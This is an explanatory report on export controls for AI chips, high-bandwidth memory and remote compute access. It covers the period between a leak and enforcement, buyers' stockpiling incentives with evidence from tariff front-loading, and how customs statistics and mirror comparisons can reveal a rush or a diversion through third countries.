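# Monitoring stockpiling and transfers of AI chips and models before export controls take effect

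## Export controls and the time they leave for stockpiling

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In artificial intelligence, these controls mainly cover the chips that train and run large models, the memory those chips need, and the machines that make both. News of a new control usually emerges before it takes effect. The control window is the time between the first credible sign of a control and the day it takes effect. During this window, buyers can order more and sellers can ship faster, in most cases lawfully. The resulting temporary rise in orders, shipments or downloads is called a rush. Stockpiling is a narrower term for acquiring more than current use requires because supply may soon stop. Governments and outside analysts watch for both because hardware that arrives before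 a control takes effect makes the control less effective.

### Permission to ship

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It does so through the Export Administration Regulations. The statute behind them, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorizes BIS to regulate exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. It also lets BIS change the rules without prior notice or public comment, a power BIS invokes in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS can therefore choose how long after publication a rule takes effect.

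Other governments, including those of the Netherlands, Japan and China, have their own export controls. American rules reach unusually far because they also cover many goods that never enter the United States. Foreign factories make many of the most advanced chips with American software, technology or tools, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims jurisdiction over the chips on that basis. BIS explains these "foreign direct product" rules in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

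Whether a shipment needs permission depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. The Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) identifies the type of item: 3A090 covers advanced chips, 4A090 the computers that contain them, and 3A090.c high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need. Destinations fall into country groups. Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations, comes up most often and includes China.

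BIS grants permission through licenses, and it reviews applications under a stated policy that often decides the outcome in advance. For advanced chips, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS starts from a presumption of denial for most transactions involving D:5 countries or Macau, and from a presumption of approval for two less restricted country groups and the United Arab Emirates. It reviews certain lower-performance chips for China case by case. A license can carry conditions. Under a BIS rule of January 2026, printed in the Federal Register (2026), the government's daily journal of rules, a seller's shipments of a licensed chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments of that chip to customers in the United States. Some transactions fall under a license exception and need no application if the exporter meets the exception's terms.

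Three kinds of movement can need a license. Sending a server from California to a data center in Malaysia is an export. If the Malaysian owner sends it on to Vietnam, that is a reexport, even though no American is involved any longer. If the owner instead sells it to another company in Kuala Lumpur, the sale is an in-country transfer. BIS now also applies this last category to machines that stay where they are. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes the agency's position that a change from a permitted to a prohibited end use counts as a transfer.

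For years, renting a chip's computing power over the internet fell outside all three. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that a company providing computing capacity is not exporting anything, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 remote-access rule narrows that position considerably.

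### How the rules measure a chip

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them makes a poor legal limit. BIS instead uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (length of each operation in bits)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The chip industry conventionally counts this as two operations, which is the reason for the factor of two. The speed on a data sheet normally includes that factor already, so the quick method is to multiply that speed by the number of bits.

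The data sheet for the Nvidia H100, in the version built for large servers, lists about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives about 15,800. The product is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. When the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

The regulations use the chip's speed for ordinary, "dense" calculations. Nvidia also advertises a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Multiplying this headline figure instead is an easy mistake, and it gives roughly 31,700, twice the right answer.

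Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The remote-access rule sets its threshold at an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750. TPP doesn't measure memory, which is one reason HBM has a separate control, with a limit based on its bandwidth per square millimeter.

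### Leak, published rule, transition

A control window has up to three phases, and the law treats them differently.

The time for stockpiling starts with a leak or a rumor. In late August 2026, *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*, an article on the technology news site The Information, reported that a small group inside the administration was drafting what became the November rule. Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, said trade groups might see a draft as early as September. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* appeared a few days before the rule's release. Anyone in the trade who read the news therefore had about eleven weeks' warning.

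During a leak phase, only the existing rules apply. A seller may ship anything they allow, as fast as it can and whatever its motive. It may not ship goods with "knowledge" that they will go to a user or a use the existing rules forbid, and in these regulations "knowledge" includes having reason to know. Such a shipment would be diversion, which no savings clause or transition period excuses.

Most stockpiling is legal, but the legality of some purchases is an open question. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS asserted that a control dating from 2023 had always covered chips shipped on behalf of a Chinese company, for instance where that company rented more than half of a foreign data center's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises firms that read the old text more narrowly to disclose their violations. *BIS Issues Interim Final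 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls such assertions by the agency "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, some buying for rental to Chinese customers that looked lawful was unlawful at the time.

A leaked rule can also fail to take effect. Tom's Hardware reports that in March 2026 the Commerce Department put out a tiered licensing scheme for advanced chips and withdrew it a little over a week later, after the American AI industry objected. Officials may also hint that controls are coming without saying which products they will cover or when they will start. When companies complained that the October 2022 controls had surprised them, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that it had signaled its intentions in speeches at its 2022 annual conference.

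Once a rule is published, sellers know which chips it covers and how long they have before it takes effect. Until then, the old rules still govern every shipment. The October 2023 rules are the clearest example. A later announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirms that it released them on 17 October. BIS delayed most of the changes by 30 days to gather comments. Nvidia had by then filled its Chinese orders for the year. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company was pushing to deliver some of its 2024 orders before the deadline.

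In a filing of 24 October, Nvidia disclosed that the government had made the license requirement effective immediately, instead of after 30 days, for its A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S products. BIS can do this with an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement on a single company at once and without a published rule. A seller planning around an announced date therefore risks having BIS move the date up for it alone.

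In the transition period the rule is in force, but some transactions may still go ahead on the old terms. Which ones depends on how BIS grants the relief. If it sets a later compliance date, exporters can take and ship new orders on the old terms until then. A savings clause protects only goods already on their way. Under the one in the November 2026 rule, shipments en route on the publication date may finish under the old terms if they are complete within 30 days, as A&O Shearman explains. A crate that left the airport on 18 November could therefore arrive lawfully, while an identical one that left on 20 November needed a license if the new rule covered its destination.

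The same rule gives data centers a different kind of relief. Those that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau must obtain a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A&O Shearman describes this as a 90-day application window, although the text requires data centers to have the license by then. WilmerHale notes that the bureau does not identify the prohibition that such a license would lift.

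### Five windows, with dates

A stockpiling window usually has an official end date, but its start date is seldom official because setting it requires judging which rumor was credible. The table therefore counts from the release of each control.

| Control | Release | Day it bound | What could still move after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rule of October 2023 | 17 October 2023 | Planned for 17 November 2023; immediate for the Nvidia products named in its filing of 24 October | Anything lawful before, for a month; for those Nvidia products, about a week |
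| HBM control | 2 December 2024, about six months after the first press reports | Effective 2 December; compliance due 31 December | HBM, including new orders, until 31 December |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | Most compliance due 15 May 2025, the rest 15 January 2026; never enforced | Anything lawful before, for about four months |
| License requirement for Nvidia's H20 | 9 April 2025, by notice to the company | The same day | Nothing without a license |
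| Remote-access rule | 15 November 2026, after press reports from late August | 19 November 2026 | Goods en route, for 30 days; existing service to restricted customers, for 90 days |

Other sources report several of these dates differently. For the HBM control, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the delay to 31 December applies only to certain items bound for specially marked companies on the Entity List, a US blacklist. But the Federal Register text, which is legally binding, also gives the HBM controls themselves the later compliance date. HBM suppliers therefore had four more weeks than a reader of the firm's summary would think.

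The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for advanced chips across most of the world. BIS gives its publication date as 15 January 2025. A summary on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' notices, mistakenly gives the effective date, 13 January, as the publication date. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg also reports the May deadline. BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and the remote-access rule later removed it formally. The rule had the longest official window of the five but led to no control.

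Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay below the existing limits. The company disclosed in a filing on 15 April 2025 that the government had notified it of the requirement on 9 April. The government published no rule in the Federal Register, so the public learned of the requirement from Nvidia almost a week after it took effect. Anyone watching only published rules would have missed the end of the window for stockpiling.

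Most law firms date the release of the remote-access rule to 16 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the text for public inspection. The agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. The published-rule phase therefore lasted three or four days, too short to arrange much that was not already under way. Counting from 19 November, the period for goods en route ends on 19 December 2026 and the one for data centers on 17 February 2027. Both periods were still running on 4 December.

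A suspended control also leaves time for stockpiling. The BIS Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. BIS suspended the rule that November for a year, and has since prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Suppliers of those affiliates do not need a leak to know when the control may return.

### What people mean by stockpiling

Reports of stockpiling before a control can refer to four different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

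The October 2023 rule put in doubt over $5 billion of orders that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had placed with Nvidia for 2024. Those orders are a measure of how much the companies wanted to buy, but a canceled order adds no computing power to a stockpile.

Larger deliveries mean that goods have actually moved, but they can occur without new orders. Nvidia's attempt to ship 2024 orders in the autumn of 2023, for example, would have raised deliveries without any new order. If no control had followed, the extra shipments would have reduced the following year's deliveries, and the total over both years might not have changed.

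Larger idle stocks are chips or memory sitting in a warehouse. Only these meet the strict definition of stockpiling, which is holding more than current use requires. Huawei's store of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the best-known example. A surge in deliveries doesn't always create idle stock, since a buyer short of computing power may install every chip on the day it arrives. An idle chip also doesn't prove that its owner was preparing for export controls, because the owner may be waiting for a building or a power connection.

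A company can secure computing power in advance by leasing chips instead of buying them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), by the middle of the decade companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in neighboring countries. A Chinese developer that leases a cluster in Thailand for two years is about as well prepared for a new control as one that stockpiles chips, even though it owns no chips and has imported none.

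The November 2026 rule treats chips differently depending on whether they had been ordered, shipped or delivered. If a Malaysian company with no American parent had ordered advanced chips that had not shipped by 19 November, it got no relief, and its supplier now needs a license. If the chips were in transit that day, the company had until 19 December to receive them. Chips already on its premises, idle or running, need no new permission while their use stays within the rules. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that they can need a license later if the owner turns them over to restricted customers. If the company was renting significant capacity to such customers before the rule was published, it has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license.

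## Why buyers rush and how a rule's timing changes the rush

A company that expects to need chips in six months can buy them now or wait. If it buys now, it ties up money in idle hardware that may lose value as newer chips come out. If it waits and a control takes effect in the meantime, it must pay more for a replacement or do without. Economists treat this as an inventory problem.

### The buyer's calculation

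Early purchase pays when

p × m > r × T

Here p is the chance that a control cuts off supply before the buyer needs the chip, and m is the extra cost of a replacement after the control, as a share of today's price. The yearly cost of holding the chip is r, which covers interest, storage and loss of value, and T is the holding time in years.

Take an invented chip that costs $30,000. Holding it for six months at 30 percent a year costs 15 percent of the price, or $4,500. If a replacement after the control costs 50 percent more, the buyer who waited pays an extra $15,000. A 30 percent chance of paying $15,000 is worth $4,500, so early purchase pays once the chance of a cut-off exceeds 30 percent. That threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

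| Assumption | Cost of holding | Extra cost after the control | Early purchase pays above a chance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15% | 50% | 30% |
| Buyer needs the chip in 3 months | 7.5% | 50% | 15% |
| Buyer needs the chip in 12 months | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Holding costs 50% a year | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Replacement costs twice as much | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| Replacement costs only 10% more | 15% | 10% | Never pays |

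Solving the same formula for time gives T = p × m ÷ r, the number of years of future needs worth buying now. With the starting numbers, a buyer who is certain the control will come would stock up for 20 months. A buyer who sees a 60 percent chance would stock up for a year, and one who sees a 30 percent chance for six months.

The arithmetic measures the 50 percent premium against today's price. But if the chip's price would have fallen 15 percent by then anyway, and the premium applies to the lower price, the threshold rises to about 35 percent. The formula also assumes that the chip sits idle. A buyer who is short of computing power and can install the chip at once starts earning from it immediately, so buying early may cost almost nothing, and even a faint rumor can justify the order.

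### What importers did before tariffs

Most of the evidence on such behavior comes from tariffs, where economists call it front-loading. During the 1990s, tariffs on Chinese goods would have jumped if the United States had not renewed China's most-favored-nation status each year. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2024) used monthly trade data to show that imports rose before these decisions and fell after renewal. The swing from peak to trough was 62 percent of the possible tariff change, so a threatened increase of 30 percentage points would correspond to a swing of about 19 percent.

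Importers apparently did this even though they saw only a small chance of non-renewal, which the study estimates at about 3.2 percent a year. In the invented chip example, a chance that low would justify bringing forward less than three weeks of purchases. Importers facing an unlikely threat can still shift the timing of a shipment, which is enough to make monthly figures jump, but they have little reason to stockpile a year's supply.

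The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 were more likely, and companies prepared for longer. Carreras-Valle and Lee (2026), in *Tariff Front-Running*, matched shipping records to the accounts of 5,776 listed companies that imported into the United States and followed each company from six quarters before its first significant tariff increase to six quarters after. Imports and inventories began to rise about four quarters before the increase, which is roughly the time between the opening of the government's trade investigations and the first tariffs. One quarter before the increase, the affected companies' imports were 8.9 percent higher and their inventories 2.7 percent higher than expected from the comparison. The companies also bought more of the same products from countries that the tariffs did not target.

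Not every announced tariff produced a rush. Carreras-Valle and Lee found clear front-loading for three of the four lists of Chinese goods, but almost none for the last, which covered clothing, shoes and televisions. Imports of goods on the largest list peaked more than once, including in late 2018, ahead of a tariff increase that was planned for 1 January 2019 but delayed until May. Of three earlier studies that Carreras-Valle and Lee review, one found no early rise in imports, one a moderate rise and one significant stockpiling by retailers. Imports of goods that are hard to replace, which have a high m in the formula, can also respond strongly even when the average response is weak. Cook and Dzholos (2025) report in *Did Importers Try to Front-Run Recent Tariffs on China?* that imports of Chinese electric-vehicle batteries rose 15 percent after Washington announced higher tariffs in May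 2024.

The rush of early 2025 was larger and had a published deadline. *Racing Against Tariffs* (de Soyres, Goernemann and Machol, 2025) uses trade and national accounts data to show that exports to the United States spiked in March, just before the tariff announcement scheduled for 2 April. In Taiwan, net exports added almost 10 percentage points to annualized growth in the first quarter. Exporters met part of the demand from stock. Across countries, each extra percentage point of growth from net exports was associated with about 0.4 points less from inventories.

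Sellers can also rush goods to one market by delaying shipments to others. Chinese exports to the United States in December 2024 were 15.6 percent higher than a year earlier, compared with average annual growth of 5.6 percent over the preceding decade. In *Understanding China's 2024–25 Frontloading from the Lens of Product-Level Export Baskets*, Lu and Milkov (2026) divided Chinese customs data into groups of products that tend to move together and tracked where each group went. Exporters prioritized American orders until March 2025, at the expense of countries that buy a similar mix of goods. When shipments to the United States collapsed in April and May, those countries received more, which suggests that exporters were filling postponed orders.

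### How chips differ from tariffed goods

A tariff raises the price of a good, whereas a denied license removes the lawful supplier, so the buyer's extra cost depends on what substitutes remain. In early 2025 the think tank IFP estimated that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, ran finished models (inference) at about 60 percent of the speed of an Nvidia H100. It rated the H20, which Nvidia could still sell in China at the time, 20 percent faster than the H100, so a buyer would have needed two Huawei chips to replace one H20. If each Huawei chip had cost as much as an H20, the replacement would have cost twice as much, which puts the threshold in the table at 15 percent. IFP also expected Huawei to run short of parts after making about a million chips, so many buyers might have found no substitute.

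Chips lose value as they age, which discourages stockpiling. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, cites an estimate that the power of AI chips has doubled every two years since 2006. Its letter to the Commerce Department, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), uses the estimate to argue that controls become more effective over time. If the price of an old chip halved every two years, it would fall by about 29 percent a year, close to the rate in the invented example. But that rate applies to buyers who can get newer chips. A control would block Chinese buyers from getting them, so a stockpiled chip would hold its value better in China than elsewhere. The prospect of a control therefore lowers the expected cost of hoarding.

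Scarce supply limits how large a rush can become. IFP describes Nvidia as limited by manufacturing capacity, with several customers willing to buy each chip it makes. A factory already running at full capacity can't add much output in the few weeks before a deadline, so, as with the Chinese exporters, extra chips for one group of customers have to come from stock or from other customers' orders. Long queues also force buyers to decide earlier. A shoe importer can wait until the last month to see whether a tariff is coming, but a chip buyer who waits for certainty may order too late for the seller to deliver in time. Leaks are therefore likely to affect orders well before they affect shipments.

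Hurried purchases are hard to separate from new demand for hardware in the 2025 tariff figures. American imports of European chemicals jumped in March and fell back in April, as expected when buyers rush. De Soyres and colleagues show that imports of Taiwanese information technology also jumped, but then kept climbing. CEIC, a data vendor, compared three American sectors and found the most front-loading in computers and electronics. Inventories relative to sales also fell most steeply in that sector, so evidently much of the equipment was not piling up.

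AI data center construction explains a good part of this. AI-related goods, which face lighter tariffs, made up 23 percent of American imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026). Using an economic model, Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse* that imports would have fallen by 10 percent without the investment boom. A jump in chip shipments before a control is therefore weaker evidence of a rush than the same jump in chemicals.

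### The seller's side

Sellers gain from a rush because revenue arrives sooner and some of those sales would never happen after the control. But they also risk making goods for a deadline and then missing it. Suppose a chip costs $40 to make, sells for $100 in the restricted market and is worth nothing anywhere else. The seller gains $60 if it ships in time and loses $40 if it doesn't, so making the chip is profitable on average if the chance of missing the deadline is below 60 percent.

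The result changes if the seller could use the same factory capacity to make a chip for another customer at the same profit. Selling to the restricted market then means giving up a safe sale for a risky one, so the seller has little reason to favor that market unless buyers there pay more or pay in advance. A fully booked chipmaker may therefore be less eager to sell before the controls take effect than its customers there are to buy.

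A seller has its own reason to rush when it has already made chips for the restricted market. Customers outside China could buy better chips than Nvidia's H20, so each finished H20 was worth most if it shipped before a new control took effect. Shortly before the license requirement became public in April 2025, IFP counted more than $16 billion of pending orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for over 1.3 million H20s. China had roughly a million at the time. All three companies were also expanding their AI services, so the size of the orders doesn't prove that they feared a control. The requirement still left Nvidia with a product line that had few other buyers.

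### How governments can shrink a rush

A government can try to reduce stockpiling by keeping a planned control secret, but this works only until buyers learn of the plan. In the nearly six months between the leak of the high-bandwidth memory control and the rule itself, Huawei bought about a year's supply, according to IFP. Secrecy also keeps officials from consulting engineers and customs staff who could find mistakes in the draft.

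A rule that takes effect immediately leaves no time for deliveries after it is announced. IFP recommended an is-informed letter to stop orders of Nvidia's H20 chips, shortly before Nvidia disclosed the April 2025 notice. But such a letter binds only the company that receives it, so rivals can keep selling similar products until they receive their own. It can also block delivery of goods that a customer ordered in good faith.

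Sudden controls also have a less visible drawback. Once buyers learn that rules can arrive without warning, they have reason to keep larger stocks all the time. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told a defense forum that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the 2022 to 2024 controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the remark. Such a threat may discourage chip designers, but it also gives Chinese buyers a reason to order a redesigned chip the day it goes on sale. CSIS mentions significant stockpiling in China between the 2022 and 2023 rules.

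Short savings clauses limit what can still arrive after the rule takes effect and remove the incentive to send shipments by slow or roundabout routes. But if a storm or customs inspection delays a shipment, the exporter may need a license for goods that were lawful to ship when they left.

A government can also choose a cut-off date for relief that falls before the announcement. The November 2026 remote-access rule used its publication date, so a data center that signed up restricted customers in October, after the leak, could still qualify for the 90-day relief. With a mid-August cut-off, it would not have qualified and would have gained nothing by acting on the leak. An earlier date needn't make past conduct illegal, because it only decides who gets relief. But it would deny relief to companies that signed ordinary contracts in September without having heard the rumor. Companies could also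 backdate contracts to qualify, so officials need records that are hard to forge, such as bank transfers and air waybills.

Quotas based on past purchases can also encourage a rush. Suppose a rule limits each buyer to 80 percent of the number of chips it bought the previous year. A company that normally buys 1,000 chips would get a quota of 800. If it hears of the plan beforehand and buys 1,500, its quota rises to 1,200. Each extra chip raises the later quota by 0.8 chips, which makes buying worthwhile even for a company with no immediate use for the hardware. Basing the quota on an earlier year removes this incentive, although it treats new and fast-growing companies badly. The American cap of January 2026 avoids the problem because it depends on the seller's American sales, so Chinese companies can't raise it by buying more.

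In January 2026 the Chinese government asked some Chinese technology companies to halt orders for Nvidia's H200 chips while it decided whether, and on what conditions, to allow them in. RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders* cites a report by The Information, based on people familiar with the matter, that one aim was to discourage companies from stockpiling before the decision. According to the same report, Beijing was expected to require purchases of domestic chips. Chinese ministries did not comment, and the embassy in Washington gave only a general statement on self-reliance and cooperation.

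President Trump's administration had by then approved H200 exports in principle, in return for a quarter of the revenue, but licenses were still being processed. Chinese companies therefore faced two possible cut-offs, one from Washington and one from Beijing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that week that demand was strong and that the company would treat purchase orders as the sign of Chinese approval. A halt in orders would have suggested to Nvidia that Beijing had not approved the purchases, even before any chip could lawfully ship. An analyst who read the halt as a lack of demand would have been mistaken.

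### Notice or speed

The first argument for giving advance notice is legal, but it is weak in the United States, where BIS doesn't have to give prior notice or take comments. The greater legal risk is in applying a rule retroactively, as the dispute over the bureau's reading of its 2023 control illustrates. Other governments must follow their own procedures, some of which take longer.

A stronger argument is that rules written in a hurry contain gaps. The October 2022 controls restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia lowered that speed and sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China. According to IFP, the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it, and the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek trained leading models largely on H800s and H20s. Consultation might have exposed the gap earlier. But the companies best placed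 to point it out also stood to profit from it, so industry comments do not guarantee a tighter rule.

Allied cooperation is the hardest part of an export control to do without. CSIS argues that the controls' success depends on other countries adopting them, and points to the Netherlands, which agreed in March 2023 to restrict advanced chipmaking machines after American diplomacy. Two South Korean companies held 91 percent of the high-bandwidth memory market that year. The United States can claim legal authority over their products, but enforcement is much easier with South Korea's help. Talks with allies take months, and each ministry or company that joins them could leak the plan.

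In a letter of 29 April 2025, about two weeks before the AI Diffusion Rule's main compliance date, Anthropic warned that a delay would give China "a window to smuggle chips via third countries". Unlike the lawful stockpiling that most controls allow before they take effect, smuggling was illegal with or without the rule. Anthropic was concerned that chips would keep flowing with fewer checks to countries from which smugglers could send them on. Its letter did not include an estimate of how many chips a delay would let through. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and has a commercial interest in their running short of computing power. BIS abandoned the rule the following month.

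How much a notice period adds to stockpiles depends on the product. Chipmakers can store memory until they need it, and Huawei bought a year's worth in about six months. Six months' notice of a control on a chip that is sold out for the year would probably add far less to Chinese stocks, unless the seller filled Chinese orders first. BIS can also put a rule into force first and take comments afterward, as it did with the interim final rule of November 2026. Companies can then point out errors without gaining months in which to buy, but they must comply with the flawed rule until BIS corrects it.

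## What customs statistics show

Researchers could measure front-loading before tariffs because customs offices count almost everything that crosses a border and publish the totals every month. The same statistics cover servers, memory and chipmaking machines, so they are among the earliest public evidence of a rush before an export control. But they are easy to misread, because the product categories are much broader than "AI chip" and traders who break export rules can falsify their declarations.

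### The paper trail of one server

In late 2025 the Taiwanese company Gigabyte, which builds servers with Nvidia chips, shipped a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a customer in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that the rack was in a Shanghai data center, although US rules restrict exports of such chips to China. The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte matched the serial numbers to its own shipment and said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that the rack was a sample unit and that Gigabyte said it had shipped with all the required permits.

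Only some steps on such a route leave a customs record. TSMC makes and packages most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Chips sent to an assembler there cross no border, so export statistics omit them. The high-bandwidth memory mostly comes from South Korea and appears in Korean exports and Taiwanese imports. Customs records the finished rack when it leaves Taiwan and again when it enters Malaysia. If a Malaysian distributor buys the rack and sells it to a local data center, customs has no record of that sale, even though US law may count it as an in-country transfer. Shipping the rack on to China should produce two more declarations.

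| Crossing | Who files | Main contents | When totals usually appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Taiwan | Exporter or its broker | Product code, quantity, weight, value, buyer, destination | Headline figures within about ten days of the month's end |
| Entering Malaysia | Importer or its agent | The same details, plus country of origin | Around the 20th of the next month |
| Leaving Malaysia | Exporter or its agent | Product code, quantity, value, destination | Around the 20th of the next month |
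| Entering China | Importer or its agent | Product code, quantity, value, country of origin and country of dispatch | Headline figures in the first half of the next month, details by product and country around the 20th |

American customs statistics omit this rack because it never entered the United States. When goods do enter, the importer of record reports their ten-digit product code, country of origin, port, quantity and value, according to the data blog AI Analytics. The Census Bureau publishes monthly totals by code, country and port about five weeks after the month ends. AI Analytics' *Census Foreign Trade Statistics* calls this the most detailed goods-trade database in the world.

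Most countries keep individual customs declarations confidential and publish only totals. A rack like Gigabyte's costs several million dollars, too little to stand out in Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia, which came to almost $1.9 billion in March 2025. The totals can reveal a rush of many hundreds of servers. Bloomberg identified the chips in Gigabyte's rack from serial numbers in Chinese documents.

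### Which codes contain AI hardware

Nearly all countries classify traded goods under the Harmonized System (HS), whose codes have the same meaning everywhere for the first six digits. Countries add further digits for their own purposes. Five codes or groups of codes matter most for AI hardware, but all of them also cover many other goods.

| HS code | AI hardware in it | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|
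| 8471.50 | Most complete AI servers | Ordinary web and office servers, desktop computers sold without a screen |
| 8471.80 | Some accelerator and server units | Control units, adapters and other add-on devices for computers |
| 8473.30 | Accelerators mounted on circuit boards | Motherboards, gaming graphics cards, cases, fans |
| 8542 | Unmounted AI chips (8542.31) and high-bandwidth memory (8542.32) | Processors for phones, cars and appliances, and ordinary memory |
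| 8486 | Lithography, etching and deposition machines | Equipment for older chips and flat screens, and spare parts |

Sellers and analysts don't always use the same customs code. Nvidia classifies its servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. But OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), a set of charts from a trade-data platform, uses 8471.80 for servers and 8542.31 for AI chips. It puts world imports under 8542.31 at $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's entire data center revenue was about $48 billion in the financial year closest to 2023, so most of those imports must have been something other than AI chips. A rush to stockpile AI accelerators could double their shipments without changing that total much.

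A customs code for chips also misses chips that arrive inside other products. Customs statistics count a phone's processor as part of the phone and an H100 inside a server as part of the server. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) estimates that the United States needs to import about 15 percent of the world's chips on top of those it makes, but the country reports importing only $40 billion worth, or 3 percent of world chip imports.

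Taiwan's trade is harder to study through international databases. BACI, which many researchers use because it reconciles countries' trade records, lists Taiwan under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), according to World Trade Atlas (2026). Taiwan's own figures are a better source for its monthly exports.

Value per kilogram can help identify AI servers within a broad customs code. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes a US indictment that covers a shipment of 27 servers worth about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. Nvidia's own server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so at that price it would be worth about $2,150 a kilogram. An ordinary server that cost $8,000 and weighed 25 kilograms would be worth $320 a kilogram. If the average for a route rises from $320 to $1,000 a kilogram, AI servers probably make up a bit over a third of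 the weight. The method fails if traders declare false values or if ordinary servers also become more expensive.

The United States now sorts its own imports more finely. Its tariff on advanced AI chips applies to goods under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 that meet certain performance thresholds, and importers claiming an exemption, such as for use in an American data center, must enter a special code. The legal site Consilium Law describes seven such exemptions. In principle, these entries separate advanced chips from other computer parts, but they cover only goods entering the United States, and no such codes exist for the routes through Southeast Asia.

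### Comparing both sides of a border

An export from Malaysia to China should appear in Malaysia's export figures and again in China's import figures. Analysts compare the two figures using a method called mirror statistics. They choose a product code and a period, convert both figures to one currency and subtract the recorded exports from the recorded imports. Some gap is normal even when everyone reports honestly, so analysts spend most of their effort estimating how large that normal gap could be.

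Most countries record exports at their value on leaving the country and imports at their value on arrival, including freight and insurance, so imports look larger than exports of the same goods. If a server is worth $300,000 when it leaves and costs $9,000 to fly and insure, the importing country records $309,000, a gap of 3 percent. American figures need a different adjustment because the Census Bureau's customs value for imports excludes international freight and insurance.

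Differences in timing between export and import records matter most when comparing short periods. A server that leaves on 30 December and clears customs on 2 January counts as an export in one year and an import in the next. The lag is usually days for airfreight and weeks for sea freight, so comparing totals over a year or two removes most of the mismatch.

When goods are sold through an intermediary, the exporting and importing countries may record different trading partners. If a Malaysian company sells servers to a Hong Kong dealer who resells them to a buyer in Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, while China may record an import from Malaysia. United Nations data list Hong Kong separately from mainland China, so the same goods can be counted as exports twice. AEI notes that this somewhat inflates the world total for chip exports, which was about $800 billion in 2023. Goods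 that are only transferred between planes in a country usually don't appear in its trade figures.

The two countries may also use different rules to record where goods came from and where they went. Exporters report the last destination they know of. China's standard import tables use the country of origin, meaning the place of manufacture, even when the goods were dispatched from somewhere else. A server assembled in Penang and sold to China through Singapore is therefore recorded as a Malaysian export to Singapore but a Chinese import from Malaysia, which makes China's imports from Malaysia look too large. A Taiwanese server that spends a month in a Malaysian warehouse before going to China should be recorded as a Malaysian export to China but a Chinese import from Taiwan, which makes China's imports from Malaysia look too small.

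After adjusting for transport, the calculation is

unexplained gap = imports ÷ (1 + freight and insurance rate) − exports

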